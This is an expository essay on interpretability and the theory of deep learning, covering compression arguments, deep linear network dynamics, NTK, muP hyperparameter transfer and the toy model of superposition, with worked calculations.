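A chip has a neat hierarchy because people designed it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued that a trained network may have nothing comparable. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording thought that people understood the code well but hardly understood the weights.

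Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for judging positions in Go, where any small set leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. They reported that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not interpret even the compressed networks.

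They attributed this to the complexity of the world. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them. Most of the information in a capable network comes from its data in this way, so they concluded that researchers should try to understand networks through the parts that can be described briefly: the architecture, the objective and the learning rule.

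Lillicrap and Kording also rejected the comparison with physics that makes the Ising model attractive. A few variables, such as temperature and pressure, can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and the effects of their past interactions fade quickly. In a brain, each neuron may be different, and its connections may preserve effects from much earlier in the animal's life.

Whether a short recipe can explain much about a finished system is partly an empirical question, and some recent evidence indicates that it can. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that a few biological constraints, such as limited energy and firing rates that cannot be negative, together with the demands of a task, predict what single neurons respond to. If so, researchers can derive some properties of a trained system without tracing its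 connections.

But the recipe alone doesn't determine the network. The same code produces different networks when trained on photographs of birds and on photographs of cars, and the photographs are not a short description of either network. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can communicate the data in a form people would grasp. Even with the data, we would need a theory of how training uses them, and the exact theories of learning cover only heavily simplified networks.

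The recipe is also better for explaining why training produced a network than for explaining what the network computes. Lillicrap and Kording are right that the recipe is more useful than the weights to an engineer deciding how to train the next network. But nobody can learn from the recipe why an existing network mistook one particular bird for a car, or which internal change would correct the mistake.

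### From incompressible weights to useless circuits

Lillicrap and Kording's argument doesn't rule out a useful description of the circuits, even if nobody can compress the weights, and they don't claim that it does. They allow that someone may invent an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and that rough descriptions of simple functions, such as the control of eye movements, could help with prediction.

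They require a compact description to do the whole task about as well as the network does. A circuit description usually covers one behaviour. In Go, for example, nobody can write down how to judge every position, but any player can explain why opponents can't capture a group of stones with two separate empty points inside it (two "eyes"). That explanation is short and exact, and it correctly predicts what happens if one eye is filled in.

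A network might also store many facts using one mechanism. A description of the 6502 doesn't get longer as more games are written for it, because the games are in memory. If a network looks up the colour of a balloon and the colour of a fire engine in the same way, researchers could describe the lookup without listing the facts. But networks have no designer who keeps storage and processing apart, so researchers have to find out in each case whether the two are separate.

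A more technical reply is that a network can be incompressible as a whole and still use only a small part of itself on each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses this idea to split a network's weights into components that together reproduce the original network. The method makes each component as simple as possible and keeps as few as possible active on any given input. If a network had 10,000 components and used 20 at a time, specifying which 20 would take about 205 bits, and a researcher explaining one output would have 20 components to study instead of 10,000.

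*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which has the same aim, warns that a short description of the weights that matter on an input is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation they perform. Twenty components could still interact in ways nobody can follow. So the compression argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write a short account of everything a large network does, but it doesn't show how many individual behaviours have short accounts.

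### Which details are relevant

Philosophers of biology have had a similar argument about detail. The new mechanists hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it and how they work together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Carl Craver considered the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse only a "mechanism sketch". The model gives a role to channels that open and close in the cell's membrane but does not specify the molecules that open and close them. Critics, including Batterman and Rice, took the mechanists to believe that more detail always makes an explanation better.

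Craver and Kaplan (2020) denied this. Kohar (2018), in *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts*, quotes their definitions from an earlier version. On their account, every explanation addresses why P happened instead of some alternative P′. The complete mechanism for that contrast contains all the factors relevant to it and no others. Other things being equal, a model that includes more of these factors than another explains the contrast better, but adding irrelevant details doesn't improve the explanation.

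The right explanation of the chip's behavior depends on the question. If someone asks why the screen shows Donkey Kong instead of Space Invaders, the answer is the program in memory. Facts about transistors don't improve that answer, because the processor is the same for both games. If someone asks why a damaged processor gets 7 + 1 wrong but 6 + 1 right, the adder's wiring is relevant, because in binary 7 + 1 requires a carry from the last digit and 6 + 1 does not.

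Kohar objects that the account produces too many mechanisms. A car is travelling at 90 km/h instead of 88, instead of 80, and instead of standing still. If every contrast has its own mechanism, the car has an unlimited number of mechanisms, and most of them have the same parts. Kohar prefers to say that there is one mechanism and that contrasts belong to the questions people ask about it. A scientist answers such a question by naming parts of the mechanism and the replacements that would have produced the alternative.

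A later and more serious objection is that Craver and Kaplan don't make clear how to decide what is relevant to a contrast. One such contrast is Donkey Kong starting instead of failing to start. Forcing on any one of at least 1,560 transistors would have produced the failure, so all of them seem relevant, and the complete answer lists almost half the chip's transistors. Kohar's version allows any of these transistors as an answer but gives no reason to prefer one. A better answer would name what the failures have in common, perhaps that some instruction gives the wrong result, but finding that answer requires already knowing that the chip executes instructions.

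When circuit researchers choose a pair of prompts, they also choose a contrast. In the example of the capitals of France and Italy, the question is why the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome". Patching between the two prompts can reveal the parts that carry information about the country. It will miss any part that makes the model answer with a city, because that part does the same thing on both prompts. A circuit that is complete for one contrast can therefore omit parts that matter for another.

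A useful rule from Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, is that an explanation should cite specific facts and broad generalizations. If a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, the explanation should cite Bob's cough and the generalization that the conductor is annoyed if anyone coughs. Someone reporting a circuit can likewise name the exact attention head that copies a word and state the rule for any head that copies words in that way. Bradley also thinks that more information always improves an explanation, other things being equal. Applied to the specific facts about a network, that view would favour a list of every weight, which no one could reason with.

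### Toy models for toy tasks

Some neuroscientists have responded to increasingly large models by arguing for much smaller ones. *Not playing around*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, borrows Jorge Luis Borges's story of mapmakers who draw a map as large as their kingdom. The essay's modern example is Centaur, a language model with more than 70 billion parameters that researchers used to model people's behaviour in simple psychology experiments, such as pressing a button for one colour and not another. Centaur has roughly 1,000 times as many connections as a fruit fly's nervous system. Networks of one to four neurons can solve many tasks like the ones in those experiments.

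As with Schelling's model of segregation, this doesn't show that people solve the tasks in the same way. The essay is more convincing about testing methods. It describes a network with a single hidden neuron in which silencing one neuron or connection at a time gives an inaccurate picture of how the network works. This can happen when a neuron fires if either of two inputs is active. When both are active, cutting either connection alone changes nothing, so each looks useless. There is little reason to trust a method on a large network if it fails on one this small, but success on the small network would be much weaker evidence that it works on the large one.

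In that study, researchers silenced combinations of parts instead, and they later applied their method to a model with 56 billion parameters. For each game, the 6502 experiment needed 3,510 lesions, but testing every pair would take more than six million. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites a theoretical result that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Real networks may be easier, but researchers can't assume that single ablations will be enough.

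In its case for toy models, The Transmitter concedes that tiny networks would struggle with the more natural tasks that neuroscientists increasingly study, and that some phenomena appear only at scale. In deep vision networks, for example, early layers seem to represent edges, later ones shapes, and still later ones whole objects, a progression that a network with three neurons doesn't have.

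## Deep linear networks and the theory of learning

Lillicrap and Kording urged researchers to understand networks through their architecture, objective and learning rule instead of their weights. Researchers can do this exactly for deep linear networks, which are neural networks without the nonlinear functions between layers. These networks can compute only linear functions, but they often learn in sudden stages, as realistic networks do. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived a short formula that gives the whole course of their training under the right assumptions.

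### Learning one mode at a time

The output of a linear network with two layers of weights is y = W₂W₁x. Multiplying W₂ by W₁ gives a single table of weights, so one layer could compute the same function. But the second layer changes how the network learns, because the effect of changing a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other.

Saxe and colleagues measured performance by the squared error and made three simplifications. They whitened the inputs, so that every input had the same variance and no two were correlated. They made the learning steps so small that training became continuous, with a time scale τ equal to one over the learning rate. They also started from small weights already aligned with the patterns in the data.

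Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into these patterns, or modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, with a strength s. In data about living things, for example, a strong mode might link the inputs that distinguish plants from animals to outputs such as having roots or moving. A weaker mode might distinguish robins from canaries.

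Because of the aligned start, each mode has its own path through the hidden layer, with a weight a leading in and a weight b leading out. The network's current version of the mode has strength u = ab, and gradient descent on the error gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)
τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

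The factor s − u is the remaining error, and it slows learning down towards the end. The factor u slows it down at the beginning, since changing the weight into the hidden layer has almost no effect on the output while the weight leading out is close to zero. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

Here u₀ is the starting value. The mode reaches half its final strength at time (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀).

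Suppose the data contain a mode of strength 3 and a mode of strength 1, and the network's learned strength for each starts at 0.01. The network learns half of the stronger mode by (τ/6) ln 299, or about 0.95τ, and half of the weaker one by (τ/2) ln 99, or about 2.30τ. At 0.95τ, its learned strength for the weaker mode is only 0.06.

### Changing the start, the data and the depth

The theory predicts what will happen if someone training such a network changes u₀, s or the number of layers. Starting both modes at one millionth instead of 0.01 moves their halfway points to about 2.49τ and 6.91τ. The squared error begins at 3² + 1² = 10 and drops to about 1 as the network learns the strong mode. It stays there from roughly 3τ to 5τ before falling again, so someone watching only the error might think that training had finished. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep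 Linear Networks* (2026) describes these plateaus geometrically, as training passing close to a series of saddle points, where the loss is flat in most directions but still falls in at least one.

Changing the data changes s. If new data double the strength of the weak mode, its halfway point moves from 2.30τ to 1.32τ, while the strong mode's curve stays the same. An experimenter can also reweight the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the formula to a simplified model of next-word prediction and shows that a suitable weighting makes the network learn all the modes at the same time.

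For D layers of weights with equal starting values, the equation becomes

τ du/dt = D u^(2 − 2/D) (s − u)

With one layer, the equation becomes τ du/dt = s − u. Both modes are then half learned at about 0.69τ and there is no plateau, so the stages come from having more than one layer. With three layers, a mode has a longer plateau and a steeper rise than with two, because it grows only a third as fast at u = 0.01 but one and a half times as fast at u = 1.

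Saxe and colleagues also predicted that very deep linear networks need not take many more steps to train than shallower ones, provided the modes don't start too small. They tested this by training networks of up to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits. When each layer began as a random orthogonal matrix, which turns its input without stretching it, the number of steps hardly depended on depth. With ordinary random weights, scaled to preserve the average size of the signal, the number of steps grew with depth. Many such layers together stretch a few directions enormously and shrink nearly all the others.

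These predictions concern interventions on training, and their variables can differ within a single network, which is what Hitchcock and Woodward ask of a deep explanation. However, the formula doesn't specify which hidden neurons carry a mode. It holds for any set of perpendicular directions in the hidden layer, so two networks can follow identical curves with different internal weights. A circuit researcher who wanted to ablate one mode would still have to find where it is in the network.

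### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network, using the tanh function, which flattens large values. The data were 32 artificial items related like the species in a family tree. The modes appeared at roughly the predicted times, but they warned that this probably depended on the task. A tanh network with small weights is almost linear, so they expected their solutions to describe early training well and to become less accurate as the weights grew.

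The order of learning seems to transfer to nonlinear networks better than the exact timing. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which nonlinear networks learn simpler functions before more complex ones. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), practical choices that work well for deep linear models in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data, also work for highly nonlinear ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses linear networks as modules in a theory of networks with ReLU functions, which turn negative numbers into zero.

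A nonlinear network, however, can learn simple features first and never go on to learn complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features had no effect. In the linear theory, a network with a large enough hidden layer eventually learns every mode. The theory doesn't cover these experiments, because whitening removes correlations between redundant inputs and a linear network can't represent the complex features. Someone who relied on it here might wrongly expect the network to learn those features with longer training.

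The formula describes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with other optimizers, such as Adam and Muon. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) solves the deep linear network for spectral gradient descent, an idealized relative of Muon, and finds that it learns faster but loses the bias towards simple solutions. "Strong modes first" is therefore a result about plain gradient descent and may not hold for models trained with other optimizers.

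Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, lists the deep linear results as an example of idealized theory and argues that such theory rarely leads to predictions anyone can check in a modern network. That is a little unfair to Saxe and colleagues, who did compare their theory with a nonlinear network, though a small one trained on artificial data. Diaz-Rodriguez wants theorists to name a signature, meaning a measurable pattern that should appear in a realistic network if the theory is right, and to say where it should disappear.

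### A network that is linear in its weights

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, comes with a signature of this kind. A deep linear network is linear in its inputs. The theory of the NTK instead treats a network as linear in its weights, by assuming that the weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f records how much each weight affects the output, and the approximation fixes it at its starting value. The network can still be a complicated function of x. How much a training step on one input x′ changes the output on another input x then depends on a fixed number,

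K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This K is the NTK. With it, training on squared error reduces to kernel regression, a standard statistical method, and theorists can calculate how well the network will do on new data. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) explains that the architecture determines the kernel, and that the kernels of common architectures strongly favour simple functions.

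In the two-weight example, this approximation loses the long wait, the sudden rise and the order of learning. The exact equation was τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u), and the NTK version holds a² + b² at its starting value, which is 0.02 when a and b both start at 0.1. The modes of strength 3 and 1 then both take between 34τ and 35τ to reach half strength, instead of 0.95τ and 2.30τ.

But if a starts at 10 and b at 0, the network can learn a mode of strength 3 by raising b to about 0.3. Over training, a² + b² changes by less than 0.2 per cent, and the approximation is excellent. Theorists call this kind of training lazy, because the weights barely move, and the other kind rich. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its loss fell but its weights hardly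 changed. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the neurons grew and gathered around the three directions used by the smaller network.

Under the usual scaling of the starting weights, an infinitely wide network is lazy, meaning that its hidden activations stay essentially the same during training and it learns no features. This makes the NTK a poor toy model for circuit research, which studies features produced by training. The NTK also tends to overestimate how much data a network needs. According to Diaz-Rodriguez, a real network should follow its linearized version early in training, more closely if it is wider, and depart from it as its features change. An earlier study found this pattern in image classifiers. Simon and colleagues add that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) may be close to lazy, so the approximation could be more useful there.

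### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. Their five lines of evidence include solvable models, such as deep linear networks, and limits, such as infinite width. They conjecture that practical networks roughly approximate infinite ones. They say that a general benefit of finite size that nobody could get in any other way would refute this conjecture.

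Their third line of evidence is that simple empirical laws describe large networks. The loss falls along a power law as developers add data, computing power or weights. Another law concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. On a valley-shaped loss with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηh. Once h exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than it started. With a learning rate of 0.1 the threshold is 20, and at a curvature of 25 each step would land 1.5 times as far away on the other side. In networks trained on the full dataset at every step, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Doubling the learning rate should therefore halve the final sharpness.

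The other two lines of evidence are the behaviour that many different networks share and theories that explain what hyperparameters do. Hyperparameters are the settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate and the size of the starting weights.

Theorists can largely explain why sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but not why it rises in realistic networks. Nobody can reliably calculate the exponents of the power laws in advance, although researchers have proposed several explanations, including one based on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

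Simon and colleagues want the theory to predict coarse statistics such as the average loss and the sharpness. They expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and they accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic ones. They also think it is too low-level for questions about meaning, such as which feature represents French text, and leave those to mechanistic interpretability. They compare their own programme to physics and interpretability to biology.

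They expect interpretability and the theory of learning to help each other. Circuit researchers often assume that features are directions in activation space, that only a few matter on any input, and that each behaviour depends on a small part of the network. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. In return, circuit researchers find mechanisms in trained networks, and theorists can try to explain how those mechanisms form. This division is sensible, but theory has yet to give interpretability most of the help they expect. Even a precise definition of a feature is among the open problems they list.

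Sceptics point out that people have sought a theory of deep learning for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that modern networks have provided many new phenomena to explain, that experiments are now quick, and that other sciences also took decades. They answer the objection that language models are too complicated by arguing that theories of small parts of the system are already useful. Others say we need a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary, but they also want a theory of how networks learn from the data.

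Their reply to the suggestion that AI will solve the problem first is weaker, because it relies partly on a forecast that human experts will stay involved. They also argue that people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can understand, and this argument holds whether humans or AI discover the theory.

### Tuning a small network to train a large one

Hyperparameter transfer is the best example of simplified theory guiding interventions on large networks. Finding good hyperparameters takes many trial runs, which are too expensive for the largest models. Developers would like to tune a small network and copy its settings to a large one, but this fails when networks are scaled in the usual way. In one image-classification experiment, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten as the width (the number of neurons per layer) rose from 256 to 8,192.

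Yang and colleagues, in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), explain the problem using a linear network with one input, one output and n hidden neurons, f(x) = (V·U)x. In the usual scheme, the entries of U have a typical size of 1 and those of V a typical size of 1/√n. After one learning step with a learning rate of 1, the product V·U becomes

V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V

where θ is a number that depends on the data and the error. U·U is a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n. At a width of 100, the step changes the product by about 100θ, and at a width of 10,000 by about 10,000θ. Lowering the learning rate everywhere would prevent this, but other parts of a large network would then learn too slowly.

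The remedy is the maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Yang and Edward Hu had introduced earlier. It shrinks the entries of V to a typical size of 1/n and sets the learning rate to 1/n for V and n for U. The two middle terms become (θ/n) U·U and θn V·V, which are both about θ at any width. A step now has the same effect in a narrow network as in a wide one. The features of an infinitely wide network also still change during training, which they don't in the NTK limit.

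Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its hyperparameters to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model, which then outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size and was comparable to one twice as large. The hyperparameters may not explain all of this improvement, because the new model also used a different form of attention and more precise arithmetic. The experiment with BERT, an earlier language model, gives clearer evidence. Training diverged when they copied hyperparameters from a small model without μP, but with μP the resulting model outperformed a well-tuned baseline.

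Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, report that many openly documented language models use variants of μP. They add that Llama 4's developers used an internal method called MetaP, and that Grok-2's configuration files suggest that it used μP.

### Why transfer works so well

Yang and colleagues admitted that their theory doesn't explain why a network's best hyperparameters converge much faster than its loss as width grows. Transferring hyperparameters from a small network to a large one depends on this. The small network must be wide enough for its best hyperparameters to have settled, but if its loss had settled too, nobody would need the large network. Simon and colleagues acknowledge the same gap. The theory describes what happens as width goes to infinity, whereas the width of a real model is far smaller than the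 size of its dataset.

Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, used deep linear networks to prove part of the result. With L trained layers and a single training example x with d entries, the best learning rate for the first step approaches d/(L‖x‖²) as the network gets wider. This limit doesn't depend on width, so a rate that suits one wide network also suits a wider one. Under the standard scaling, the best rate shrinks towards zero as width grows. Hayou proved that transfer also holds at later steps, but only for linear networks. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (October 2026) still describes Hayou's proof as the first formal proof of transfer across widths.

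A proof that the best learning rate converges doesn't show that it converges fast enough to be useful. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) worked out how fast it must converge. Suppose the loss at width n differs from its limit by about n^(−α), and the best hyperparameters differ from their limit by about n^(−β). Transfer then saves computation over tuning the large model directly only if β is greater than α/2. They also built a toy problem in which μP wasn't enough, because the best learning rate barely moved up to a width of 8,192 and then changed abruptly. Fast transfer must therefore depend on μP and also on something about realistic data and training.

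Ghosh and colleagues suggest that most of the improvement in the loss comes from a few directions in each weight matrix. These directions behave almost identically at every width and determine the best learning rate, while many weaker directions account for the advantage of wider networks. Their measurements on language models trained with the Adam optimizer fit this explanation. With Muon, the improvement is spread over more directions, so the explanation may not apply to every optimizer.

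Other researchers doubt that μP works for the reasons its theory gives. The derivation assumes that weight updates stay strongly aligned with the activations they act on. Kosson and colleagues found that in language models this assumption holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, keeps learning comparable across widths. This works only if developers adjust the weight decay so that μP doesn't change the rate of shrinking. They conclude that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and they could largely reproduce its benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites research in which transfer works mainly early in training unless developers adjust the weight decay.

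Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, applied ablation to the training recipe. For GPT-style models, μP differs from their version of the standard recipe in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations. Almost all of μP's benefit came from a higher learning rate for the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Making only that change to the standard recipe gave hyperparameter transfer about as good as μP's, and reversing it in μP brought back the instability.

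This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Kosson and colleagues' result, because the two groups made different comparisons. Kalra and Barkeshli started from a recipe that slows learning in every layer as width grows, including the embedding layer, where this isn't needed. Kosson and colleagues mostly studied what keeps the hidden layers learning at a comparable rate later in training. The difference between these explanations matters in practice because a developer who followed μP's original derivation throughout a long training run would leave the weight decay setting alone, and in Kosson and colleagues' experiments the learning rate then transferred poorly.

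## The toy model of superposition

A deep linear network can carry no more modes than its narrowest layer has neurons, so at best it keeps the strongest ones. In 2022, researchers mostly at the AI company Anthropic showed that one nonlinear function at the output removes this limit. Their toy network stored more features than its hidden layer had dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. They built the network to explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated features, and it has since shaped how researchers look for features in language models.

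### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A single neuron in an image classifier may respond both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits hard to trace, because researchers can't tell from a neuron's activation alone which of its meanings the next layer is using, and ablating the neuron disturbs all of them at once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) proposed that polysemantic neurons appear because a network has more useful features to represent than neurons. Many features are also rare. Most words in a large body of text don't refer to Martin Luther King, so a neuron reserved for him would be inactive almost all the time. Features that seldom occur together can share neurons and rarely interfere with each other.

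Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. In a layer with two neurons and two features, one feature per neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back separates the features perfectly. The survey also describes simplified models in which random starting weights lead several features to share one neuron, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

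Superposition is a claim about the directions of features, so a researcher has to know what the features are to test it directly. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, but in a toy model the experimenter chooses them.

### A narrow layer and sparse features

The input to the toy network is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a table of weights W to get a shorter list of m hidden values, h = Wx, and then tries to recover the original:

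x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it wrote it. The bias b adds a constant to each output before the ReLU acts on it. Training minimizes the average of

L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i costs.

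Without the ReLU, this is a linear network, and Elhage and colleagues used the results of Saxe and colleagues to show that its loss behaves like

Σ I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ I_j (W_i · W_j)²

with the right-hand sum running over all pairs of different features. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is interference, the error that one feature causes in the output for another when their directions overlap. In a linear network, an extra feature always causes at least as much interference as it saves in error, so the network stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest.

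The ReLU makes some interference harmless. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with value 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the network recovers all three features exactly from the two numbers in its hidden layer. But if all three features are active with the same value, their directions cancel and the hidden layer is zero. An input with no active features gives the same result, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

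Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features of different importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

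### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is independently active with probability p, and an active feature's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

To share the dimension, give the features opposite weights, W = (1, −1), and set the bias to zero. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active, with values of 0.9 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Each output is then wrong by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, there are two outputs, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is

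2 × p² × 1/6 = p²/3

Alternatively, give the whole dimension to x₁ and always output the mean of x₂, which is p/2. The expected loss is then the variance of x₂:

p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

Sharing gives a lower loss when p is below 4/7 (about 0.57). At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without it. At p = 0.8, the loss is 0.213 with sharing and 0.107 without it.

The boundary also depends on importance. If x₁ has importance 1 and x₂ has a lower importance I, then by the same calculation, sharing is better when p < 2I/(1 + 2.5I). If x₂ is one tenth as important as x₁, p has to be below 0.16.

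This calculation compares two solutions with weights chosen by hand, but other solutions exist. Making both weights in the shared solution 6 per cent larger lowers its loss at p = 4/7 from 0.109 to 0.105, so sharing has the lower loss where the simpler calculation gives a tie. Shi and colleagues describe another solution, the "confused feature", which Tom McGrath reported in a comment published with the original paper. When both features are common and important, a network without biases can learn two equal positive weights of about 0.71 and output the average of the two features for both. This solution has an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4, compared with p/3 for a network without biases that stores only one feature.

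A researcher who tests for a feature in a real network with a linear probe, a simple linear predictor trained on activations, could wrongly conclude that the network hardly represents it. In the example, the best linear estimate of x₁ from the hidden value x₁ − x₂ accounts for only half of the variation in x₁, however rare the features are, while the ReLU recovers rare features almost perfectly.

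### Phase changes and polygons

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this smallest size on many combinations of sparsity and importance, keeping the first feature's importance at 1 and varying the second's from 0.1 to 10. The second feature was sometimes not represented, sometimes had the dimension to itself and sometimes shared it with the first. A small change in sparsity or importance could abruptly switch the result from one of these to another, which they call a phase change. This happens because, as at p = 4/7, the losses of two different solutions cross and the optimum jumps from one to the other.

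In a larger network, with 400 identical features and 30 hidden dimensions, they measured the share of a dimension that each feature received:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape: 1/2 for pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which have eight corners. Several of these shapes also solve the physics problem of how to place charges that repel one another on a sphere.

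Researchers can use the toy model to answer "what if" questions about training data. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally common features arranged in a pentagon, then made one rarer. The other four moved closer to it, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the network stopped representing it and arranged the others as two opposite pairs. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, while those that always occurred together were at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. In Hitchcock and Woodward's terms, variables such as frequency and correlation make the explanation deeper.

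The trade-off between missing features and interference is more robust than the geometric shapes. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry looked "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to their model. Later work by Shi and colleagues supports this view. They report that a related toy model with a different loss can put its features in one large overlapping block where the ReLU model forms small shapes, and that correlated data can produce clusters and cycles. In Strevens's terms, the choice of loss and the assumption of independent features both make a difference to the shapes, so the toy result gives little reason to expect pentagons in a language model.

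Even the kind of phase change depends on the size of the toy model, since the best solution changes abruptly in the two-feature network but continuously in a much larger one. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model with 10,000 equally common features, about 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, some features had almost no weight, although nothing in the data distinguished them from the rest. As the width grew, the share of represented features rose smoothly, reaching 100 per cent at a critical width. With n features, E active on average, this width grows roughly as E ln(n/E), so raising E from 50 to 100 makes it about 1.7 times as large.

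### Looking for the features of real networks

If a language model stores its features in superposition, researchers might recover them by reversing the toy model's process, inferring the features and their directions from the hidden activations. Elhage and colleagues suggested this approach and an alternative, which is to train networks that have no superposition. Removing superposition is easy in the toy model but raises its loss, and they expected it to hurt performance significantly in a large network.

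The usual tool for recovering features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations h of the first. In a simple version, it computes

f = ReLU(Ah + a)
ĥ = Df + d

and training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_k

The list f is usually much longer than h. Its entries are called latents, and the penalty λ keeps most of them at zero on any given input. Each column of D is a candidate direction for one feature. Transcoders, a related method, approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

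Guo and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders and similar methods have extracted millions of directions from the hidden layers of language models, citing research that includes work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Shi and colleagues review cases in which researchers used recovered features to monitor a model for a concept, steer its output or edit what it had learned. These successes fit the toy model's assumptions that features are directions and that few are active at once. If both assumptions were badly wrong, it would be hard to explain why changing a model's activations along one recovered direction should have a specific effect.

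But a sparse autoencoder can score well on some standard evaluations without having found the directions that the network uses. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with autoencoders whose directions could hardly move from their random starting positions. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Such evaluations often measure how well a description in words predicts when a latent is active, and a latent can be easy to describe even if no later layer uses it.

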